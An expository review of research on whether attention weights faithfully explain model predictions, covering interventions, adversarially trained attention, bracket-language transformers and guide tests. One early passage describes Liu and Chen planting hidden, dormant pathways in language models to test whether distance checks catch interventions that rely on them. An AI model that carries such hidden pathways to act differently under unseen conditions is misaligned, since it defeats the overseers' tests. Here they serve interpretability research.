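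An intervention can look harmless and still distort later tests. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, a patch produces the expected class as long as a second, unrelated signal stays below 0.75. Above that value, the network switches to a third class. Without the patch, the signal would have to reach 1 to cause the switch. A researcher who tested the patch only with weak signals would miss this change, and testing every possible context is infeasible.

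Discarding interventions that take a model too far from its usual states may not remove the misleading ones. Liu and Chen tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that succeeded through planted pathways. Those interventions were, if anything, closer to the model's natural states than the ones that succeeded without the pathways.

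Liu and Chen also found that methods that search for an effective intervention are especially prone to this error. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the search's successes on the "he" or "she" task relied on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share from nearly all to under 5%. Ordinary patches that replace a whole state were much less prone to the error. In unmodified models, none of the successful ones showed signs of relying on unusual activity.

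That is encouraging, but Liu and Chen's check has two limitations. In models with planted pathways, it detected 80–94% of the wrong successes when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. Liu and Chen also applied it only to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and not to the attention heads.

One advantage of overriding attention weights over most of these methods is that the result is always an average of vectors the model has already computed. In "a dull film", every override produces a point inside the triangle formed by the three hidden states, whereas a patch that adds a vector can move a state anywhere. Still, a point inside the triangle may be far from any average the model would produce on its own, and in a transformer many more layers then process it.

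### Borrowing weights from another text

A milder experiment, called an interchange intervention, uses only values that the model computed on another actual input. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher suspects that one of the network's internal units stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the unit's value, then runs it on 1, 3 and 5 with the recorded value in place of the unit's own. If the unit stores the sum, the recorded value is $4+5=9$, and the second output should be $9+5=14$ instead of the usual $1+3+5=9$. If the prediction holds for all pairs of inputs, the unit plays the role the researcher suspected.

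The same can be done with attention. Suppose the classifier also reads "a fine film", with weights of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25 and token logits of 1, 3 and 0. Exchanging only the weights between the two reviews gives these probabilities of a positive review:

| | Weights from "a dull film" | Weights from "a fine film" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from "a dull film" | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hidden states from "a fine film" | 0.91 | 0.88 |

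Nearly all the difference between the two predictions comes from the hidden states. Giving "a dull film" the attention weights the model computes for "a fine film" would have barely changed the prediction.

Importing weights answers part of the objection to detached weights, because a trained module computed them. But it computed them for other hidden states, and changing $\alpha$ alone creates a pair $(h,\alpha)$ that the model would not produce, wherever the new weights come from. The final layer receives only the weighted average of the hidden states, so a researcher who worries about unnatural states should compare the new average with those the model produces on ordinary texts.

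The milder experiment can also reveal less. The middle word gets most of the attention in both reviews, so exchanging their weights hardly tests whether the emphasis on that word matters. If the weights from a third text, "one long yawn", were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, using them on "a dull film" would raise the probability to 0.20. Putting all the attention on "a" by hand raises it to 0.73, but the module may never produce those weights for any text. A researcher has to choose between weights that resemble the originals and weights that would reveal a dependence on attention.

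In practice, the two texts also need the same number of tokens, and their positions should correspond. Pairs built from one template, such as the sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, can meet these conditions, but two movie reviews usually cannot, because the fortieth word of one does not correspond to the fortieth word of the other.

### Shifting attention in language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, a July 2026 paper, changed attention without bypassing the query-key computation. It concerns function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). One hypothesis is that these tokens relay context from earlier in a text. If the relay depends on how much attention they get, giving them more attention should help the model use that context.

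The intervention adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token before the softmax:

$$a'_t=\frac{\exp(s_t+\delta f_t)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k+\delta f_k)},\qquad f_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if token }t\text{ is a function token}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The experiment applied the same $\delta$ to every head in every layer, with values from 0.1 to 2. Since the model still computes the scores $s_t$ itself, the new attention patterns keep much of their original structure.

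The paper first checks that the intervention changed attention. At the largest $\delta$, mean attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (24%). These percentages are relative to the small starting values, not to total attention.

The effects on the models were small or inconsistent:

| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect |
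|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement; largest gain 0.33 points |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances, up to 1.53 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

The paper concludes that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing rather than driving it. That would extend Jain and Wallace's result from text classifiers to language models, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't state what its percentage points measure. The only percentage it defines for such effects is the decline of attention with distance, which is not a measure of behavior. It also verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the lack of improvement matters most for the hypothesis at 40 to 90 tokens.

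The harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B is doubtful too. The largest loss came at $\delta=0.1$, which raises the ratio of a function token's weight to another token's by only about 11% if the scores are held fixed. With only two random seeds, chance could easily produce such a result, and the paper calls the finding preliminary.

A second experiment checked whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four statements about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. When the relevant statement was 80 tokens back, GPT-2 succeeded in 10% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and OPT-1.3B in 84%. Over the same distance, average attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B.

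In the paper's own figures, the model whose attention fell least retrieved the most, as the decline in attention would predict. This contradicts the paper's statement that the comparison between LLaMA and OPT runs opposite to that prediction. The three models also differ in size and design, so they cannot show that attention is the reason for the difference in retrieval, but they don't support the claim that it is irrelevant.

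Adding punctuation to the text had a clearer effect than adding attention. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens away by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. The paper attributes this to the new hidden state the model computes for each added comma, whereas the bias only directs more attention to existing hidden states. But the commas and content words were inserted in different positions, which could explain some of the difference. A bias in every layer also changes hidden states, because each layer uses the previous layer's output.

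The experiment does not isolate attention as Jain and Wallace's override did, because changing the attention weights in the first layer alters the hidden states, and therefore the attention scores, in all later layers. The result combines the effects of hundreds of heads, some of which may have helped while others did harm. The total effect could therefore be near zero even if the attention weights of individual heads matter a great deal.

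## What happens when a whole model is trained to attend elsewhere?

On all four datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter tried, a second model could put more than half of its attention on different tokens from the original and still classify about as well. They designed this test to replace Jain and Wallace's detached weights. A single set of trained parameters computes the new weights for every text, and the encoder and final layer learn together with the attention module, so the weights stay connected to the parameters.

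### The loss

The second model, called a trained adversary, has the same design as the base model. For each text, training tries to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the base model. The total variation distance (TVD) is the gap between their predictions, so the adversary learns to copy the base model's outputs. The correct label does not appear in the loss, which means that the adversary learns to copy mistakes too. Because the loss subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of attention weights, attending differently counts in the adversary's favor, most of all when the adversary concentrates on tokens that the base model almost ignores.

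The number $\lambda$ sets how large a change in the prediction a given change in attention can offset in the loss. In the invented review "a dull film", the base model's weights are 0.10, 0.74 and 0.16. Swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" gives a KL of about 1.28. If $\lambda$ is 0.0008, the attention term lowers the loss by about 0.001, so the swap reduces the total loss only if the prediction moves by less than that. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the limit rises to about 0.013.

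Wiegreffe and Pinter trained 10 to 16 adversaries per dataset, each with a different value of $\lambda$. They left out both news datasets, on which equal weights work nearly as well as learned ones. They went back to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to report the results.

### How far the attention moved

For each dataset, the table below gives the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose average JSD from the base model exceeded 0.4. The last column is for a copy trained only to imitate the base model's predictions ($\lambda=0$).

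| Dataset | Base model's F1 | Adversary's F1 | Adversary's JSD | Adversary's TVD | Plain copy's TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The JSD is at most 0.693 times the share of attention that has moved, so an average JSD of 0.405 means that at least 58% of the attention went to different tokens, and 0.514 means at least 74%. Retraining changes the predictions a little even when the model isn't trained to attend elsewhere, and the adversaries' average TVD was only 0.003 to 0.009 higher than that of the plain copies.

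Some adversaries moved much further from the original model's attention. On IMDb, one reached an average JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, and another reached 0.691, where the two models' attention hardly overlaps, with an F1 of 0.888. Wiegreffe and Pinter report these figures in an appendix. Their main text gives the example of a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances". The per-instance search had put all the weight on one token of that review, whereas the trained adversary kept more than 0.1 on each of several tokens. They present this as a sign that a distant adversary is hard to learn if it has to be consistent over a whole training set, but the appendix results suggest that it was not very hard for IMDb.

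On the Diabetes dataset, it was harder to change the attention weights without lowering F1, as Jain and Wallace had also found. When the average JSD rose to 0.646, F1 fell to 0.690, slightly below the 0.706 of a classifier that gives every position equal weight. The averages also overstate the adversary's success on this dataset, because about 80% of the test summaries are negative and the weights in those are easy to change.

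### The shape of the curve

Plotting the average TVD against the average JSD for every value of $\lambda$ gives a curve for each dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that a convex curve, flat at first and steep later, would mean that attention is easy to manipulate and would support the claim that "attention is not explanation". A concave curve would count against that claim, because even a small change in attention would change the predictions a lot.

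Most of the curves of TVD against JSD were convex. On IMDb, TVD rose from 0.011 to 0.014 as JSD went from 0.043 to 0.405, then to 0.022 at a JSD of 0.615 and 0.038 at 0.691. The steep end is partly an artifact, since JSD cannot exceed 0.693 however much accuracy the adversary loses, but the flat start is real evidence. On SST, JSD could rise with almost no further increase in TVD. Only the positive Diabetes cases gave a nearly concave curve, which fits the conjecture that those diagnoses depend on a few decisive words.

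Jain and Wallace's per-instance adversaries fall well below the curves: their attention diverges more while the prediction changes less. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the per-instance search considerably exaggerates how easy attention is to manipulate. That is fair, but part of the gap comes from retraining itself rather than from attention. The search keeps the base model's encoder and final layer, so it starts from a TVD of zero, which a retrained model does not. On SST, no model in the sweep had an average TVD below 0.030, whatever its attention, and that is three times what the search allowed for any single text.

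Wiegreffe and Pinter meant the experiment to answer Jain and Wallace, but they concede that it partly supports them. They write that it confirms that adversarial attention exists for LSTM models in some classification tasks, and that this should make anyone who hopes to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights cautious. They do not accept that the adversary's weights are as good as the originals, because those weights mostly did badly when used to guide a simpler model, a test described in the next section.

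### What a second model can prove

Training an adversary answers the objection that no module could compute the substituted weights. But the resulting evidence is about the adversary rather than the base model, and the adversary's attention may be a good guide to how the adversary itself works.

Suppose an adversary's encoder processes "a dull film" and stores the negative sentiment in the hidden state of the last word, so that the token logits are 0, 0 and −3.1 and the attention weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The probability of a positive review is 0.05, the same as the base model's, but the heatmap highlights "film" instead of "dull". The attention on "film" matters in this model, because moving all the attention to "a" would raise the probability to 0.50. In the base model, the same change raises it to 0.73. The two heatmaps differ, although each correctly identifies the hidden state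 that its own model's final layer relied on.

Such a disagreement proves unfaithfulness only if models that make the same predictions also reason the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption. In principle, the assumption could also show that a method is faithful, if every possible model that mimics the original gave the same explanation, but nobody can check every possible model. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption in other people's work without defending it, and leave open whether it is valid.

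The "film" example is a reason to reject it. Even someone who accepts it should hesitate to apply it here, because the adversaries' predictions only approximate the base model's, and only on texts like the training data.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree. The TVD/JSD curve comes closer to this than a single adversarial heatmap does, because its shape differs between positive Diabetes cases and film reviews.

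An adversary trained to attend elsewhere refutes a claim about what the task requires, but it is a poor objection to a claim about one particular network. For example, if a researcher uses a heatmap to show which words a classifier must attend to in order to recognize a negative review, a second classifier that attends to other words and does equally well is a good objection.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the whole model, so the adversary's encoder can move information to wherever the attention goes. A test closer to the base model would freeze the base model's encoder and final layer and retrain only the attention module, with the same loss.

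### Models and tasks that resist

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment with a classifier modified to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. During training they hid 15% of the tokens at random, and the encoder had to predict the missing words as well as classify the text. This added task, called masked language modeling, discourages the encoder from replacing the information about each word with the overall prediction. With this change, the average probability of the predicted class when a single token had all the attention fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on SST and from 0.81 to 0.51, barely above chance, on 20 Newsgroups.

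Adversaries of this classifier showed larger changes in predictions for the same distance in attention, with one outlier on Diabetes. This would be expected if fewer hidden states can substitute for the ones the model attends to. However, the two sets of adversaries imitate different models, so some of the extra TVD may arise because the changed classifier is harder to imitate, whatever its attention. Tutek and Šnajder also use JSD rather than KL in the loss, so their values of $\lambda$ do not correspond to Wiegreffe and Pinter's.

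They were enthusiastic about the test at first but ended up drawing few conclusions from it. They had two doubts. First, an adversary that has to repeat every error of the base model will probably exploit the same patterns in the data, and so attend to similar words, which makes attention look harder to move than it is. Second, a high JSD doesn't show whether the adversary has found another good explanation or a bad one, because nobody can tell without knowing which words would be reasonable grounds for a prediction.

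Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, trained adversaries on seven classification datasets, and the results varied widely. On AG News, the average JSD reached 0.664 with a TVD of 0.009 and an accuracy of 0.96, which is unsurprising for a dataset that hardly needs attention. On the tweets about drug reactions, the average JSD reached only 0.194.

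For question answering and for SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they could not train any adversaries with different attention. This would fit the idea that attention can vary less when the answer depends on matching a question to a particular place in the text. A badly tuned training procedure could also explain the failure, and they report no figures for these attempts. One failed procedure does not show that such adversaries are impossible, so the result is at most weak evidence that these tasks constrain attention.

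Their main measurements bear on the suspicion that an adversary's attention describes the adversary itself. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and outputs, which is how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the prediction. To do so, they grouped hidden states by attention rank, putting the most attended state from every text in one group, the second most attended in the next, and so on. They then checked whether higher-ranked groups were more informative, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. τ averaged 0.92 in ordinary BiLSTM classifiers with additive attention and was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower in the adversaries.

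So the adversarial models attended to different tokens, but still mostly to the hidden states that were most informative about their own outputs, as in the "film" example. This result concerns whole datasets rather than single texts, and hidden states rather than words, so it does not justify reading the heatmap as an explanation in terms of words.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang also froze the hidden states of an ordinary classifier and trained a new attention module from scratch. The correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. This experiment is half of the test proposed above, since it omits the reward for attending elsewhere. It suggests that once the encoder has determined which hidden states are informative, ordinary training reliably teaches an attention module to attend to them.

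### Brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) chose a task where, unlike with film reviews, it is obvious in advance what a model ought to attend to. The task used a Dyck language, which consists of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. The natural way to find out is to attend to that bracket, and earlier work had found transformers that seemed to do this.

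Wen, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer does not need to. Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and its nesting depth. Let $s(k,q)$ be the attention score that the second layer gives to bracket $k$ when it is working at closing bracket $q$. Perfect prediction on strings of any length requires that for every matched pair, with opening bracket $o$ and closing bracket $c$,

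$$s(o,q)-s(c,q)=s(o,q')-s(c,q')$$

for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ after which something is still open. With a large enough feed-forward network and suitable first-layer vectors, the condition is also sufficient.

A completed pair such as "()" does not affect what comes next. If each completed pair added something to the attention head's output, a long enough run of them would outweigh the bracket that is still open, so the contributions of the two brackets in a pair must cancel. Each bracket contributes its value vector multiplied by the exponential of its score. The value vectors do not depend on $q$, so the contributions can cancel at every $q$ only if the difference between the two scores stays the same.

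This condition restricts the differences between scores but barely restricts which bracket gets the most attention. Uniform attention satisfies it, because every difference is zero. In the string "[()", a head that attends equally to every token adds up their value vectors. The vectors for "(" and ")" cancel, leaving the vector for "[", from which the feed-forward network can predict "]". Wen, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with attention fixed to be uniform, and the models fitted the training distribution with more than 99% accuracy.

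Uniform attention can work here because the first layer has already recorded each bracket's depth, much as a BiLSTM has already spread a review's sentiment across its token representations before attention averages them. The uniform pattern is faithful to the model in that it correctly shows that the head favors no position, but it doesn't show how the model solves the task.

The theorem establishes what is possible, but training might still lead to the natural solution. Wen, Liu and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, with one head per layer, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. The strings used two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not single out the last open bracket. The team then measured how much the patterns differed between models trained from 40 random starting points,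 by summing the squared differences between all the entries of two patterns. For one 16-bracket string, the average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns made of random numbers.

The trained patterns varied about as much as random ones, which is a good deal less than they could have. Random patterns spread attention thinly, so they differ less from one another than sharply focused patterns can. Two rows that each put all their weight on a different bracket differ by 2, so focused patterns could differ by up to about 30 over the whole string.

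When the first layer had the restricted form that the theorem assumes, with one particular choice of vectors, the average variation fell to 0.24. Training found nearly the same solution each time, even though the theorem guarantees that such models have many. Changing the vectors or the learning rate, however, produced different patterns.

The models were highly accurate on short strings but far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, where models that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. Two models can therefore agree on nearly every test string but disagree on longer ones, which is another reason to be careful about inferring from equal test scores that models reason the same way.

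An attention pattern that looks meaningful may be irrelevant. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input and found that it attended only to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The model could copy through its residual connections, which carry each position's vector past the attention head unchanged.

Wen, Liu and colleagues also show that examining parameters instead of attention weights is not automatically more reliable. Two transformers that compute different functions can share an identical weight matrix at any chosen place, so researchers cannot tell what a model does from one query or key matrix alone. For Wiegreffe and Pinter's position, this means that an explanation that includes the parameters behind the attention weights must cover more than the nearest matrix. Wen, Liu and colleagues criticize methods that look at one component in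 isolation, but they accept that researchers can still work out the circuit of a particular model.

### When the pattern does matter

A later study of the same kind of task did find the natural solution. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer, one-head transformers, but with 20 to 40 types of bracket and depths of 10 to 18. In their main models, the second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The random connection is a weak control because it usually carries almost no attention, but the large drop is still strong evidence that the models rely on the connection to the matching bracket.

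The contrast with the 2023 patterns may come from the number of bracket types, the greater depth or the much longer training, but neither study isolates the cause. The two findings are compatible, because a given model's output can depend almost completely on its attention pattern even though the task does not determine that pattern.

Even in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, one training run produced a different circuit, in which the first layer's attention did the specialized work, with about the same accuracy. They found a similar difference among four models trained to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both connections.

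They established all this by overriding attention inside each model, as Serrano and Smith did when they set weights to zero. They could not have shown it by training a rival model to attend elsewhere, because that would only have produced another solution to the task, not evidence of whether the first model relied on its own attention.

### Variation without an adversary

Unlike ordinary training, Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss rewards a model for attending differently. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention varies between ordinary language models. They trained GPT-like models repeatedly from different random seeds, 50 times for most designs. They then matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another run and computed the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts.

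In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable, deeper models diverged more, and longer prompts lowered the similarity sharply. These scores take the best match among several heads, so they are higher than a comparison of fixed pairs would give. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also tended to matter more than others in their layer, so the variation is not confined to heads the model could do without. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that steadily shrinks the parameters, made the heads considerably more stable.

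Some of the variation is only in a head's position in the network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in the Pythia language models. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but in different positions. Two such models would look different in a head-by-head comparison even though both have a head that attends to the previous token.

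Training can also keep producing the same attention patterns when the task allows others. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) uses an artificial task that several combinations of attention patterns solve equally well, including some that spread attention over many overlapping positions. Training consistently produced the sparse combination, in which each head attends to its own separate positions.

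### Different attention, same algorithm?

The defense of the base model's heatmap assumed that an adversary with different attention might work by a different mechanism. A dispute about modular addition shows how hard that can be to establish. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a dial of 59 numbers, some with ordinary learned attention and others with constant attention. Both kinds represented the numbers as points on a circle.

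Zhong, Liu and colleagues concluded that the networks used different algorithms. Those with learned attention seemed to add the angles of the two points, which requires multiplication. Those with constant attention seemed to average the points and check which slice of the circle the average fell in. They based this on the networks' behavior. For example, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in networks with constant attention, but much less in those with learned attention.

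In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed networks from that study and disagreed with its conclusion. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same frequency and analyzed each group as a whole. In both kinds of network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. They conclude that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm.

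If they are right, models can differ in attention without differing in mechanism, and a trained adversary might use the same reasoning process as the base model while producing a very different heatmap. That would revive the objection to heatmaps. But one paper compares how outputs depend on inputs, and the other compares the geometry of a layer. Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption needs an agreed definition of "the same reasoning process", and there is none that would decide between the two papers.

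Examining the internals of a single network does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states under causal tests.

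## Do learned weights carry information outside their own model?

Besides training an adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed testing whether a task needs attention at all, how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, and whether one model's weights help another model. In the last of these tests, a network that processes each word in isolation classified texts better with an LSTM's attention weights than with weights it had learned itself. It is less clear that the weights therefore explain how the LSTM works.

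### Classifiers with equal weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested how much each task needs learned attention by training versions of the classifiers with equal attention weights on every position. If such a version does nearly as well as the original, the task does not require the model to weight some positions more than others.

| Dataset | F1 with learned weights | F1 with equal weights | Difference |
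|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets but kept SST as a borderline case, although its difference of 0.009 is almost the same as the difference on 20 Newsgroups.

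A model trained with attention may come to rely on it even when the task doesn't require it. A model trained with equal weights can instead develop an encoder that works without attention. Tutek and Šnajder's classifier for 20 Newsgroups lost 14.1 F1 points when they shuffled its attention weights, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's lost only 0.8 points when trained with equal weights instead of learned ones. So 20 Newsgroups may have been a fair test case after all.

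On SST, the model with equal attention weights was also a better adversary than the models trained to be adversaries. Its predictions stayed closer to the base model's than theirs did when attention differed from the base model's by a comparable amount.

### Different random seeds

Jain and Wallace measured how far attention weights could move without changing a prediction, but not how much they vary when the same model is trained more than once. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting parameters, and compared their attention with the base model's on each text.

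On SST, the weights were similar across random seeds. On Diabetes, they varied widely for summaries without the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace's search had found very different weights for those same summaries, but that result is less impressive if retraining also produces very different weights.

The paper only plots the seed results, but its appendix has numbers that give a rough sense of scale. When copies learned only to imitate the base model's predictions, their attention differed from its attention by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.043 on IMDb, 0.056 on Anemia, 0.075 on SST and 0.098 on Diabetes. The best of the trained adversaries all exceeded 0.4. Models trained independently may differ more than these copies do.

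The seed test has an advantage over Jain and Wallace's replacement experiments, because an intact model computes every set of weights. If two ordinary training runs highlight different words in a negative Diabetes summary, neither heatmap shows which words the task requires, though each might still be faithful to its own model. Stability on SST doesn't establish faithfulness either. Training produces similar weights there every time, even though equal weights would do almost as well.

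### Guiding a simpler network

For the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of network as Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, which processes each token separately, but imposed the attention weights from outside. If $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the network computes

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\tanh(Wx_t+b)\Big).$$

The imposed weights $\alpha_t$, called guides, stay fixed for each text during both training and testing, and training adjusts only the rest of the network. Good guides should direct the network, which cannot use context, to words that are informative by themselves.

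The table gives the F1 scores. The adversaries are complete models trained to attend elsewhere, as in the previous section. The last row repeats the full LSTM's scores for comparison.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
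| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *Full LSTM classifier* | *0.775* | *0.938* | *0.831* | *0.902* |

On all four datasets, the simple network did best with the LSTM's weights, second best with weights it learned itself, and worst with equal weights. With the LSTM's weights, it did as well as the LSTM on IMDb and better than an LSTM with equal weights on every dataset, so for these tasks good attention weights seem to matter more than an encoder that reads context. The differences on SST are small and could be due to chance, since there is only one score for each combination.

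Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are not arbitrary and "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". The adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides. On SST and IMDb they did much worse than equal weights, and about as badly as labeling every text positive, which would score 0.67 on either dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that adversarial weights would be as useful as the originals as guides if they were a real alternative to them.

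### Does a good guide explain the model it came from?

The guide test is in tension with the argument that attention weights' ability to explain a prediction depends on the parameters that compute them. In the test, Wiegreffe and Pinter give the weights to another network as a fixed list of numbers, without those parameters. If the link to the parameters is essential, the second network's success cannot show that the weights explain the first network's prediction. Counting that success as evidence would imply that much of what makes the weights informative does not depend on the link.

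The test is fairer than Jain and Wallace's replacement in one respect. The guided network trains with the weights it will later receive, so its final layer learns to use the averages they produce. This addresses the concern about degrading a trained model, but the test no longer involves the LSTM whose predictions needed explaining.

The best defense of the test is that it measures usefulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say only that weights that are good guides fulfill "a certain sense of explainability". Weights can be useful without being faithful, or faithful without being useful.

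Attention weights can be faithful to their own model and still be poor guides for another network. The adversary in the previous section highlights "film" in "a dull film", and its prediction does depend on that emphasis. But a network that receives only the word "film" at that position learns nothing from the emphasis. The guide test therefore penalizes any model that moves information between positions, whether or not its attention weights reflect how it works.

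Attention weights can also help another network reproduce a model's predictions without highlighting any informative words. Suppose every review contains "a" and "the". An LSTM puts 0.9 of its attention on "a" and 0.1 on "the" when it classifies a review as positive, and does the reverse when it classifies one as negative. A network that scores each word separately can learn a token logit of 3 for "a" and −3 for "the". Weighted by the LSTM's attention, these logits sum to 2.4 or −2.4, which gives a probability of 0.92 or 0.08. Neither word carries sentiment, but the network can reproduce the LSTM's prediction because the weights encode it.

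This example is invented, but Bai and colleagues' classifiers learned a similar code, attending to the letter "A" to signal a positive review. The guided network can get context only through the weights, which the LSTM computed from the whole text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results do not show how much of the benefit came this way. One could find out by training the word-by-word network with equal weights, freezing it, and only then applying the LSTM's weights. The frozen network would not have learned to use a code, so a code would not help it, but extra weight on "waste" still would.

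Even without any code, the test does not show whether the LSTM used the emphasis. High attention on "waste" would guide a simpler network very well even if shuffling the weights usually made almost no difference to the LSTM's prediction, as in Jain and Wallace's example.

### How extreme were the adversaries?

Another difficulty concerns the adversaries that supplied the poor guides. Wiegreffe and Pinter set $\lambda$, the strength of the reward for attending differently, to 0.001 for every dataset in the guide test. The adversaries they report as the best elsewhere in the paper had lower values and stayed closer to the base model's attention:

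| Dataset | Best adversary: λ | Best adversary: JSD | Adversary used as guide: JSD | Its own F1 | F1 of the network it guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.481 | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.514 | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The comparison is unfair on Diabetes because the adversary's weights came from a less accurate classifier, with an F1 of 0.690 against the base model's 0.775. Its weights were still better guides than equal weights, which scored 0.404.

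The objection is weaker for IMDb and SST, where the adversaries still classified about as well as the base models. The adversaries' weights worked in the models that learned them but failed in the word-by-word network. Weights from milder adversaries would probably have guided that network better, since they stay closer to the base model's attention, but the paper does not report that test.

The training objective may also explain why the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights as guides. If the base model gives high weight to words such as "brilliant", the adversary learns to give them low weight, and a network guided by the adversary hardly receives them. The low scores are good evidence that the words the base model weights heavily are informative by themselves, but we can infer little from them about whether the adversary's weights explain its own predictions.

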